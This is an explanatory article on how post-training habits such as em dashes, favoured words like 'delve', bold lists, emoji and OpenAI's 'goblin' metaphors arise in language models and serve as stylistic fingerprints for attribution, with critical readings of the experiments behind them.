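# Stylistic tics from post-training as fingerprints of language models and their outputs

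## What a stylistic fingerprint is and where a chatbot's style comes from

A stylistic fingerprint is the pattern of habits in wording, punctuation and layout that separates one language model's text from another's. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to act as assistants. Volunteers on Wikipedia keep a catalogue of these assistants' habits to help spot machine-written articles. Researchers also use the habits for harder tasks, such as guessing which company's model wrote a text. How reliable such a guess is depends partly on how the habit got into the model, since a habit that every model picked up in the same way can't be used to distinguish between them.

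### Tics and fingerprints

A tic is a word, phrase, punctuation mark or formatting habit that a model uses far more often than a stated comparison group, such as newspaper journalists or another model. The best-known favoured word is probably "delve", which Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* lists with "intricate" and "underscore" among the hallmarks of ChatGPT's prose. The best-known punctuation habit is the em dash, the long dash that sets off a phrase. Most keyboards have no key for it, so typing one often takes a person extra effort. For a model, as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out, it is simply another token (the unit, often a word or part of a word, in which a model reads and writes). A typical formatting habit is to answer a simple question with a numbered list in which every item opens with a bold phrase. A chatbot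 may also put an emoji before each heading, such as a suitcase or sun in an answer about packing for a weekend away. Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing* reports that the Wikipedia catalogue includes emoji, lists and em dashes under "Style".

"Far more often" means little without a comparison group. Freeburg (2026) stresses in *The Last Fingerprint* that people differ widely in how often they use the em dash, so a rate that looks excessive beside one essayist is ordinary beside another. The Wikipedia volunteers similarly caution in their catalogue, reprinted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), that the models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia's, so human writers show the same signs.

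A model's stylistic fingerprint consists mostly of features that no reader would notice. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg et al., 2024) uses the word for slight differences in how often a model uses certain words and grammatical patterns. The method is to count short runs of words, characters and parts of speech (such as an adjective followed by a noun), then train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify a text's source from the counts. Much of the useful signal can come from function words such as "the", "of" and "which". These carry little meaning of their own, so they depend less on the topic than nouns do. If one model writes "which" six times in a thousand words and another writes it four times, nobody would notice from reading a page of each. A program could detect the difference given enough pages, and it can combine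 hundreds of differences of that size. Deleting every em dash and every "delve" from a chatbot's answer therefore removes those tics but may leave most of the fingerprint.

Stylometry, the study of authorship through measurable features of style, took shape in the nineteenth century. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used it to settle who wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. In 1901, a scholar had tried to tell the playwrights John Fletcher and Philip Massinger apart by Fletcher's preference for "'em" over "them", but the attempt failed because the scholar used an edition of Massinger whose editor had changed every "'em" to "them".

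### How training gives a model its style

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, shows how the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It outputs George W. Bush's name, then a mention of the governor of Florida, then fragments that resemble calendar entries and a search log. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

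A base model can imitate many styles, but the text it learned from may already bias it toward some of them. Freeburg traces the em dash habit to this stage. Much of the web's technical writing is in Markdown, a notation that marks headings, bold type and lists with ordinary characters, and that uses various kinds of dash to signal boundaries. Freeburg thinks models carry this habit into plain prose as em dashes, because the em dash is the only one of these marks still acceptable there. Freeburg also discusses a rival explanation from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who points to digitised books from the nineteenth century, when the dash was in fashion. Both explanations are hypotheses, and Freeburg concedes that the Markdown one is hard to refute, because later training could have amplified the tendency in chatbots that use many dashes and suppressed it in those that use few.

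That later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts the next token, but now in example conversations where an assistant gives good answers. Because SFT rewards matching the examples token by token, the model learns the writers' style along with the content. The writers are often people the developer pays, but they may also be other language models, whose tics the new model can then pick up.

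Preference tuning comes next and works on whole answers. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers generally reduce this rating to which answer the rater preferred before they train on it. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) that the chosen answer need not be right, or even good, as long as the rater prefers it to the other one.

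People can't rate every answer that training will produce, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what they would choose. It gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores, s₁ and s₂, then sets the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices the raters made. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization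 (DPO) is a shorter method that skips the separate reward model and uses the rated pairs directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

One obvious source of a chatbot's style is the tastes of the people who rate its answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compare a sentence that names three benefits of exercise (better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood) with a numbered list of the same benefits. The content is the same, so a rater who picks the list is choosing its layout. Raters may also favor long answers, which can seem thorough to someone reading fast. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *From Lists to Emojis* that a small group of raters usually stands in for everyone who will use the chatbot. Some developers have a language model do the rating, and its preferences then affect the style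 too.

The reward model can exaggerate the raters' preferences. It learns these preferences from examples, and bold type is much easier to recognise than a sound argument. If it learns to score bold type highly, the chatbot can raise its score by using more of it, which Zhang and colleagues argue is easier than improving the content. Because the cycle of writing, scoring and updating repeats many times on the chatbot's own answers, a mild preference among the raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot.

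Lambert asked two versions of one Tülu 3 model, built on the same base, what RLHF is. The version trained only with SFT answered in four paragraphs of plain prose. The version that went on to DPO gave much the same information, but it began in prose, moved to five numbered points with bold openings, and continued with more lists under bold headings for "Applications" and "Challenges". A single pair of answers can't show how common this pattern is.

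Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The check rewards a correct result and does not directly score the wording around it.

Style can change after training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a chatbot places before the user's first message. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published on Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, instructs the model to avoid overusing bold type, headers and lists, and to leave out emoji unless the user asks for them or has just used one. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which programmers reach the model directly, so the same model may format its answers differently there. Prompts also vary within the app. According to the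 newer version of the page, *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version for its current models and uses others in, for example, chats with web search turned on.

Finally, a model's outputs can return as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this can reinforce a habit. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a particular word, and the model begins to use that word more. The developer then includes some of the model's answers in the SFT data, which strengthens the habit. Habits can also spread between companies if one trains on text that another's model wrote.

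Some of these routes probably make models more alike. Developers pretrain on much of the same web text, and raters in different places may all like tidy lists. A reward for a particular personality, or one company's instructions to its raters, is more likely to set a model apart. Traits that many models share can be evidence that a machine wrote a text, but identifying the model requires traits that set it apart.

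### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who point to a stylistic marker may be trying to determine whether a machine wrote a text, which model wrote it, whether one model was trained on another's outputs, or which model a service is running.

An invented case shows how much the first two differ. A newspaper editor receives a letter with nine em dashes. Among letters from the paper's human readers, one in fifty has that many. Three chatbots are in common use, and half the letters from each have that many. The dashes are then 25 times as probable if a chatbot wrote the letter as if a reader did (a figure that statisticians call a likelihood ratio), so the editor has good reason to be suspicious. The dashes don't help the editor tell which chatbot wrote the letter, since all three produce them equally often. They would help only if the chatbots differed, for instance if one of them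 never used em dashes. Real em dashes fall between these cases, since models from several developers use them freely and Freeburg finds that others don't.

Attribution means identifying the model or model family that produced a text. A model family is the successive versions and sizes of one developer's model, such as GPT or Claude. Attribution requires markers that differ between the candidates, even if those markers would look ordinary in human writing.

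Two models can write alike for several reasons. One may have trained on the other's answers, a practice called distillation that has led to disputes between companies. Or both may have learned from a third model, from web pages that already contained chatbot text, or from raters with similar tastes. So when a classifier mistakes one model's text for the other's, that alone does not establish that one learned from the other.

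A customer of a chatbot service knows that a machine is answering and wants to know whether it is the model named on the invoice. The customer can choose the prompts, send as many as they can pay for, and compare the replies with those of the genuine model. An editor with one anonymous letter can't run such a test. However, a hidden system prompt can change the style of a genuine model.

### How to read an accuracy figure

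Research on attribution usually reports accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier assigns to the right source. How good a given accuracy is depends on the number of candidates. If the test has equal numbers of texts from each model, 60 per cent is poor with two models, where guessing would get 50 per cent, but with twenty models it is twelve times the 5 per cent expected from guessing. The balance of texts matters too. If nine in ten come from one model, a program that always names that model scores 90 per cent without using style at all.

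Most such experiments are closed-set tests, in which the true source is always one of the candidates that the classifier knows. A classifier for five chatbots will name one of the five for any text, even one written by a person, unless its makers add a "none of these" option. A high score in a closed-set test therefore shows that the candidates differ from one another, but not that the classifier could handle text from another source. In a real dispute, nobody may be able to guarantee that the true source is among the candidates.

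Length matters because a fingerprint consists of rates, which are hard to measure in a short text. Suppose one model uses a certain word four times in a thousand words and another uses it eight times, scattered at random. The chance that the word is missing from a fifty-word reply is about 82 per cent for the first model and 67 per cent for the second, so its absence is almost no help in telling them apart. Over ten thousand words the expected counts are 40 and 80, and chance would rarely hide the difference. A classifier does better because it combines many features, but each feature is still harder to measure in a short text. McGovern and colleagues worked with texts of roughly 300 to 500 words and warn that shorter ones may not carry enough signal. For the same reason, a score for batches of a hundred answers from one source can't be compared with a score for single answers.

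An average over thousands of texts is also a poor guide to how to treat any one of them. If two hundred students each wrote their own essay, a detector that wrongly flags one human essay in twenty would flag about ten of them. McGovern and colleagues advise teachers not to trust any classifier's result on a student's essay until researchers know more about how certain such results can be for individual texts.

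## Experiments on how preference tuning changes words, punctuation and formatting

The most direct way to test whether preference tuning causes a chatbot's tics is to train the same model with and without it and compare the results. That takes a training pipeline and a lot of computing power, so researchers outside the large developers usually compare versions of a model that a developer has already released, or reproduce one part of the process, such as asking people to choose between two texts.

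### Words that became more common in Llama

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Meta's small model Llama 3.2-3B. Base has had only pretraining, while Instruct has also had SFT and DPO. They took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, cut each one in half, and had both versions continue from the first half. GPT-4o then removed repeated sentences and remarks such as "Certainly, here is ..." from the results. This left about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

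The adjective "nuanced" had the largest percentage increase, more than 8,000 per cent, from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2 and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Juzek and Ward also compared Instruct with the real second halves of the abstracts to see whether such increases had brought the model closer to the way scientists write. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did.

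The percentages are less precise than they look. A rate of 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in everything Base wrote. If Base had happened to use "nuanced" twice, the increase would have been about half as large, even with Instruct's count unchanged at roughly a hundred. "Radar" also made the top twenty, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct kept using the word in its continuations.

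Juzek and Ward turned these increases into a score for each word. If r_B is the word's rate in Base and r_I its rate in Instruct, then

score = (1/1000) × 100 × (r_I − r_B) / r_B

For "underscore", the difference between the rates is 120.6, about 28 times the Base rate, or 2,800 per cent. Dividing this percentage by 1,000 gives a score of 2.8. The word "of", which rose by 2 per cent, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, so an abstract that uses "underscore" twice gets 5.6 points from that word.

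This comparison can't show which part of post-training made the words more common, since Instruct differs from Base in more than preference tuning. Juzek and Ward argued that no other difference, including SFT, was known to cause overuse, which left human feedback as the most plausible cause. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) weakened that argument in *Not X, but When*, where they traced one well-known tic through the training of five model families and found that it became more common at the SFT stage in all five. The prompt, "Continue the following academic article", may also have had an effect, because Instruct has learned to follow it as an instruction, while Base processes it as more text to continue.

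### Do raters like these words?

If human feedback is responsible, raters should tend to choose texts that contain the words. Juzek and Ward first tested this in an earlier study and got a result they did not expect.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and earlier scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its training data. Juzek and Ward also found no sign that the words were especially common in any regional variety of English, although journalists had speculated that they came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria.

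Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable for the base version of Llama 2 (1.62 and 1.63, where lower means more predictable). For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable than the human ones (0.89 against 1.05). Something in post-training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but the measurement covers the whole text, so it could reflect features other than the 21 words.

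For the rating test, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to compare pairs of abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT had written one abstract in each pair with at least three of the words and the other with none. In the 607 usable ratings, people slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, raters chose the other abstract significantly more often, about 58 per cent of the time. They had no clear preference on the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some raters already associated "delve" with chatbots. Forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may also have made those abstracts worse. The test therefore provided no good evidence that raters like the words, but it was too small to rule out a slight preference for them.

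The 2025 experiment avoided some of these problems. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded every version that contained one of the 21 notorious words or was much shorter or longer than 100 words, and scored the rest. For the 30 abstracts with the widest gap between the highest and lowest scores, they showed raters those two versions side by side. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, though their lengths were almost identical.

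Companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, from countries where English is an official or widely used language. About 90 per cent were in Africa. The researchers excluded 46.8 per cent of the recruits, mostly for failing checks that they were reading the texts. The rest gave 4,039 ratings and chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4 per cent of the time.

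This difference is significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and reported a z-value of 33.2. That value comes from testing whether the share choosing the richer version differs from zero, but people with no preference would choose it half the time. Measured against one half, the same estimate gives a z of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so this experiment doesn't establish the preference, though it may well be real.

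Raters seem to have been put off by "nuanced", the word with the highest score. They chose the richer version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word stood out, as "delve" had. The word also shows a weakness in their score, because a single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a high-scoring abstract, and that number is based on about one occurrence in Base.

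### How a slight preference could become a strong habit

Even if the 52.4 per cent figure is right, a preference that small looks far too weak on its own to make a word eighty times as common. Juzek and Ward say that training repeats and scales up the preference, and a rough calculation shows how this could work.

Suppose that a reward model learned the raters' preference exactly. A 52.4 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only 0.096 points for the richer text. How much the chatbot then changes depends on how far training lets it move from its starting point. Developers usually penalise this movement, and the strength of the penalty is a number called β. If training found the perfect balance between reward and penalty, each answer's new probability would be proportional to

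old probability × e^(score/β)

With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.096 points multiplies the odds by about 2.6, so two answers that were equally likely before training would have probabilities of about 72 and 28 per cent afterwards. With β at 0.01, the odds would be about 15,000 to one. Both values are realistic. Zhang and colleagues, whose formatting experiments are described next, used 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

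Real training stops well short of the perfect balance. The two texts in a pair also differ in many words, so no single word would get the whole benefit. The calculation still shows that, with a weak enough penalty, a chatbot could end up almost always doing something that raters only barely favoured.

### Bold type, lists and emoji

Zhang and colleagues' research on formatting comes closer to the ideal test because they trained the reward models and chatbots themselves. They took rated pairs of answers and deleted any that contained bold type or lists. They then trained a reward model on the remaining pairs and tested it on answers that differed only in formatting. It scored the version with a list higher 51 per cent of the time and the version with bold type higher 57.5 per cent of the time.

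They next added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. When these made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the reward model chose lists 77.5 per cent of the time and bold type 88 per cent. Even 0.14 per cent, at most a hundred pairs, raised the figure for lists to 71.5 per cent. A developer could easily overlook so few biased pairs in its data.

The chatbots picked up the reward models' preferences. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used a lot of bold type and lists, and DPO made it use more, even when formatted answers had been deleted from the reward model's training data. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama that had only been through SFT and used less formatting. Formatting increased more when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it was trained with DPO on one fixed batch. After a first round with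 20,000 prompts, the chatbot was already about as biased as one trained on the full 60,000 in a single batch. All the experiments used small models because the team did not have the resources to test larger ones.

Whether a chatbot learns to use emoji may depend on which people or models rate the answers. In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues examined, both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold type and lists, but only GPT-4 favoured emoji. When two answers differed only in their emoji, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the one with emoji about 87 per cent of the time. For six openly available models that rate answers, the figure ranged from 15 to 97 per cent. Their ratings were much more consistent for bold type, which five of the six preferred at least 77 per cent of the time. Emoji may therefore be more useful than bold type for telling chatbots apart. Zhang and colleagues found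 that Google's Gemma models used more emoji than the Llama and Mistral models they looked at.

Later work has confirmed that these biases are hard to remove. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with a formatted answer, they removed 57 per cent of their data and got a worse reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same small amounts of biased data, and again found that deleting the biased examples made the reward model worse. *BiasReducer* (2026) still treats formatting and emoji as biases to correct. One of its tests uses real votes in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the alternative, with at least as much formatting.

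Public leaderboards give developers another reason to care about style. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for style. The ranking normally predicts each vote from the gap between two models' ratings, much as a reward model does with its scores. The correction also accounts for differences in the answers' length and formatting, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style helps explain. LMSYS reported that, with the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

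The best-known case came in April 2025, when Meta entered an emoji-heavy experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard. It ranked second, but The Decoder reported that it fell to fifth with the style correction turned on. The leaderboard's operators then published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results. They said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

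The two versions may have differed in many ways, so emoji may not explain the whole difference between second and 32nd place. The correction for length and formatting accounts for only three places. Arena later extended this correction to cover the number of emoji and how positive an answer sounds. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) point out in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that even the extended analysis can't fully separate style from quality, because cheerful answers might also tend to be better. Developers can adjust such habits in either direction. Willison also quotes OpenAI's announcement of a GPT-4o update, which lists "Fewer emojis" among the improvements.

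### Em dashes in twelve models

The em dash is harder to study because the models that use it most don't have public base versions. Freeburg asked twelve chatbots for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each chatbot wrote one set without style instructions and another with instructions to use only flowing prose, without headings, bold type or lists. The instructions didn't mention dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

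| Model | Developer | No style instruction | Plain prose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
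| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, Freeburg counted the em dashes in eight published essays by people, totaling 57,232 words. The essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Every chatbot in the table, including GPT-4.1, is below the top of that range, though several use em dashes two or three times as often as the average human essay.

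How a model responds to the instruction is at least as distinctive as how often it uses em dashes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 use them about equally often without the instruction, but adding it removes almost all of Claude's and only about a seventh of GPT-4.1's. In another test, Freeburg explicitly told four of the models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely, while GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words.

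The samples are small. Most models wrote about 10,000 words under each condition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only about 3,100. When Freeburg ran GPT-5.4 again without a style instruction for the further test, it used 0.75 em dashes per 1,000 words, roughly half the rate in the table. Essay length also matters, since Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 12.91 when it was asked for 5,000-word essays. The difference between GPT-4.1 and Llama is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the models in the middle of the table could easily change.

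Freeburg also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. If both versions used em dashes equally often, all four would still fall in the base sample about 5 per cent of the time, so this comparison is weak by itself. The tuned version's zero is better supported, because the two tuned Llama models in the table produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words. Post-training seems to have removed the base version's already rare em dashes. The number of headings, lists and other Markdown features also fell, from 28 in the base version's essays to 5 in the tuned version's.

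These counts fit Freeburg's hypothesis that models learn to use em dashes from Markdown in their pretraining data, but they don't test it directly. According to the hypothesis, em dashes remain when a model is told to avoid formatting because they are also ordinary punctuation. That describes GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 well, but it does less to explain why the same instruction nearly eliminated em dashes in Claude Opus 4.6. Freeburg attributes that result to differences in post-training. Another possible explanation is that raters find em dashes sophisticated. Freeburg objects that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't persist under the instruction in the same way, but the experiment counted only em dashes and Markdown features. A better test would count how often dashes mark structural boundaries in the training data, which Freeburg leaves to future work.

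The results suggest that pretraining on the web does not alone determine how often a chatbot uses the em dash. If all twelve models learned from similar web text, as Freeburg assumes, something later must have made their rates differ. Freeburg mostly calls this "RLHF", but acknowledges that the term is shorthand and that SFT data and other developer choices could also be responsible.

### Does preference tuning create habits or amplify them?

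Post-training as a whole makes a model's writing more recognisable. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from news stories, fiction, college essays and other sources. They kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2 per cent of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. Both kinds of text came from machines, so the detectors mostly recognise the style of an assistant.

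To separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, researchers need the model versions saved between the two stages. Few developers publish these. The Allen Institute for AI does for its Tülu and OLMo models, so these models appear often in this research.

Peng and colleagues used them to study the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", a construction that many readers associate with chatbots. It became more common from base to SFT in all five of their model families, and again after DPO in both families with a DPO version. They found a likely source for the increase after DPO in the preference data. The chosen answers were more likely than the rejected ones to contain the construction, by 14.7 per cent for Tülu 3 and 26.5 per cent for OLMo 2. Of the five reward models they tested, three preferred "not X, but Y" to a reordered "Y, not X", even when the sentence didn't need the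 contrast, and one preferred the reordered version.

However, the increases were small. Ten of the twelve open models, counting each training stage separately, used the construction less than once per 20,000 Chinese characters. It appeared about twice per 20,000 characters in the human texts and between 5 and 17 times in the output of the five commercial chatbots. The public training methods raise the rate, but not nearly to that of the commercial chatbots, whose developers don't publish the data that might explain the difference. Peng and colleagues also caution that they only observed these models. Showing that the preference data caused the increase would require retraining a model with the construction removed from that data.

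Many of the differences between models may also begin during SFT. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage of post-training. Differences in how the models formatted, opened and closed their answers became pronounced during SFT. DPO then made the content of their answers more alike, reducing the distance between them on one measure of meaning from 0.252 to 0.172. By the end of training, the models differed even more in their use of headers and in their opening and closing phrases, but less in how densely they used lists.

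The relative effect of each stage can also vary with model size, so a result from one small model may not hold even for a larger version of it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations when OLMo 2 wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the range by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion version, SFT reduced it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent.

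On this evidence, preference tuning mostly amplifies or suppresses habits that a model already has. One reason to expect this is that when a chatbot learns from ratings of its own answers, raters can't reward an emoji or a phrase that never appears in them. DPO on answers written by other models could introduce new habits, but the clearest experiments, those on bold type and lists, started with models that already used both.

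Still, "amplify" can describe a very large change. Llama's base version used "nuanced" about once in more than two million words, too rarely for a reader to notice. Whatever raised that to about a hundred occurrences effectively created the tic, even if the word was there before. OpenAI describes a similar change in its account of how its models came to mention goblins, and it had the advantage of being able to examine its own training data.

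## OpenAI's account of how its models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, even in answers about unrelated subjects. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI described how it had traced this habit to one reward.

### From user complaints to one reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

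A rise of 175 per cent means "goblin" was 2.75 times as common as before. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the word appeared before or after the rise. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. It thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time it varied with the personality a user chose. A ChatGPT personality is a preset style that OpenAI creates partly through the system prompt. According to an OpenAI chart, goblin mentions rose by 3,881 per cent between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the "Nerdy" personality, by 737 per cent under "Quirky" and by 265 per cent under "Friendly". They rose by 64 per cent under the default personality, and fell under "Efficient" and "Professional".

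Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. It therefore had 0.667/0.025, or about 27 times, the average number of mentions per response. The other personalities together had 0.333/0.975, or about a third of the average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins at roughly 78 times the rate of all other answers.

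Training may not explain all of that difference. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which could encourage whimsical metaphors in any model. People who pick a personality called Nerdy may also ask more questions about fantasy games. But the concentration of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses counts against the idea that the models just picked up an internet fashion, which OpenAI would expect to show up more evenly.

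Users had proposed a similar explanation. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, an online discussion that OpenAI links to, one user pointed out that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine" when a system behaves unpredictably. This may well be how the models learned the metaphor, but it doesn't explain why one personality used it so much more than the others.

OpenAI suspected that the training meant to make models follow a chosen personality was amplifying the habit. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare a model's answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited.

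That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI also didn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that could produce 76.2 per cent is 21, with the creature words ahead in 16. Even with 21, if the reward didn't depend on the words and the datasets were independent, the creature words would be ahead in 16 or more only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI picked out this reward after looking at others, which makes a lopsided result somewhat more likely to turn up by chance.

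Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that the reward only favoured certain topics, but answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a neutral word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again, much as Zhang and colleagues changed only the formatting of an answer. The distinction may not matter much for the growth of the tic, because if playful answers score well and often contain goblins, training will make goblins more common whether or not the reward model responds to the word itself.

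### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model answered with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other answers. To find out why, the company tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, both with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from one answer in a hundred to one in ten, the rate without it might have risen from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand.

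Such a spread is plausible because the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce the answers under every personality. The system prompt is only part of the text the model processes before answering. An update that makes "goblin" more probable after one prompt can easily make it more probable after others.

The figures for the released models are harder to reconcile with an equal rise. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions became about 40 times as common under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6 times as common under the default one. Both results can be correct, because the equal rise was measured in samples taken during training, while these figures come from answers to real users. Later training may have suppressed the habit more in default answers, or the habit may have depended on a playful conversation. OpenAI's post does not explain the difference.

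The two rates could also have risen together because of a common cause, such as another reward that favoured mentions of creatures whatever the prompt. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, by showing whether goblin mentions still spread. OpenAI reports no such experiment and says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

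The habit could also reach later models, because developers may reuse answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples. If those answers mention goblins, the next model starts its own reinforcement learning with a stronger habit and mentions goblins more often, so the cycle can repeat. The habit then no longer depends entirely on the reward that started it.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search confirms that the data contained examples that could feed a feedback loop. It can't establish how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from those examples without a count or a comparison with a model trained on cleaned data.

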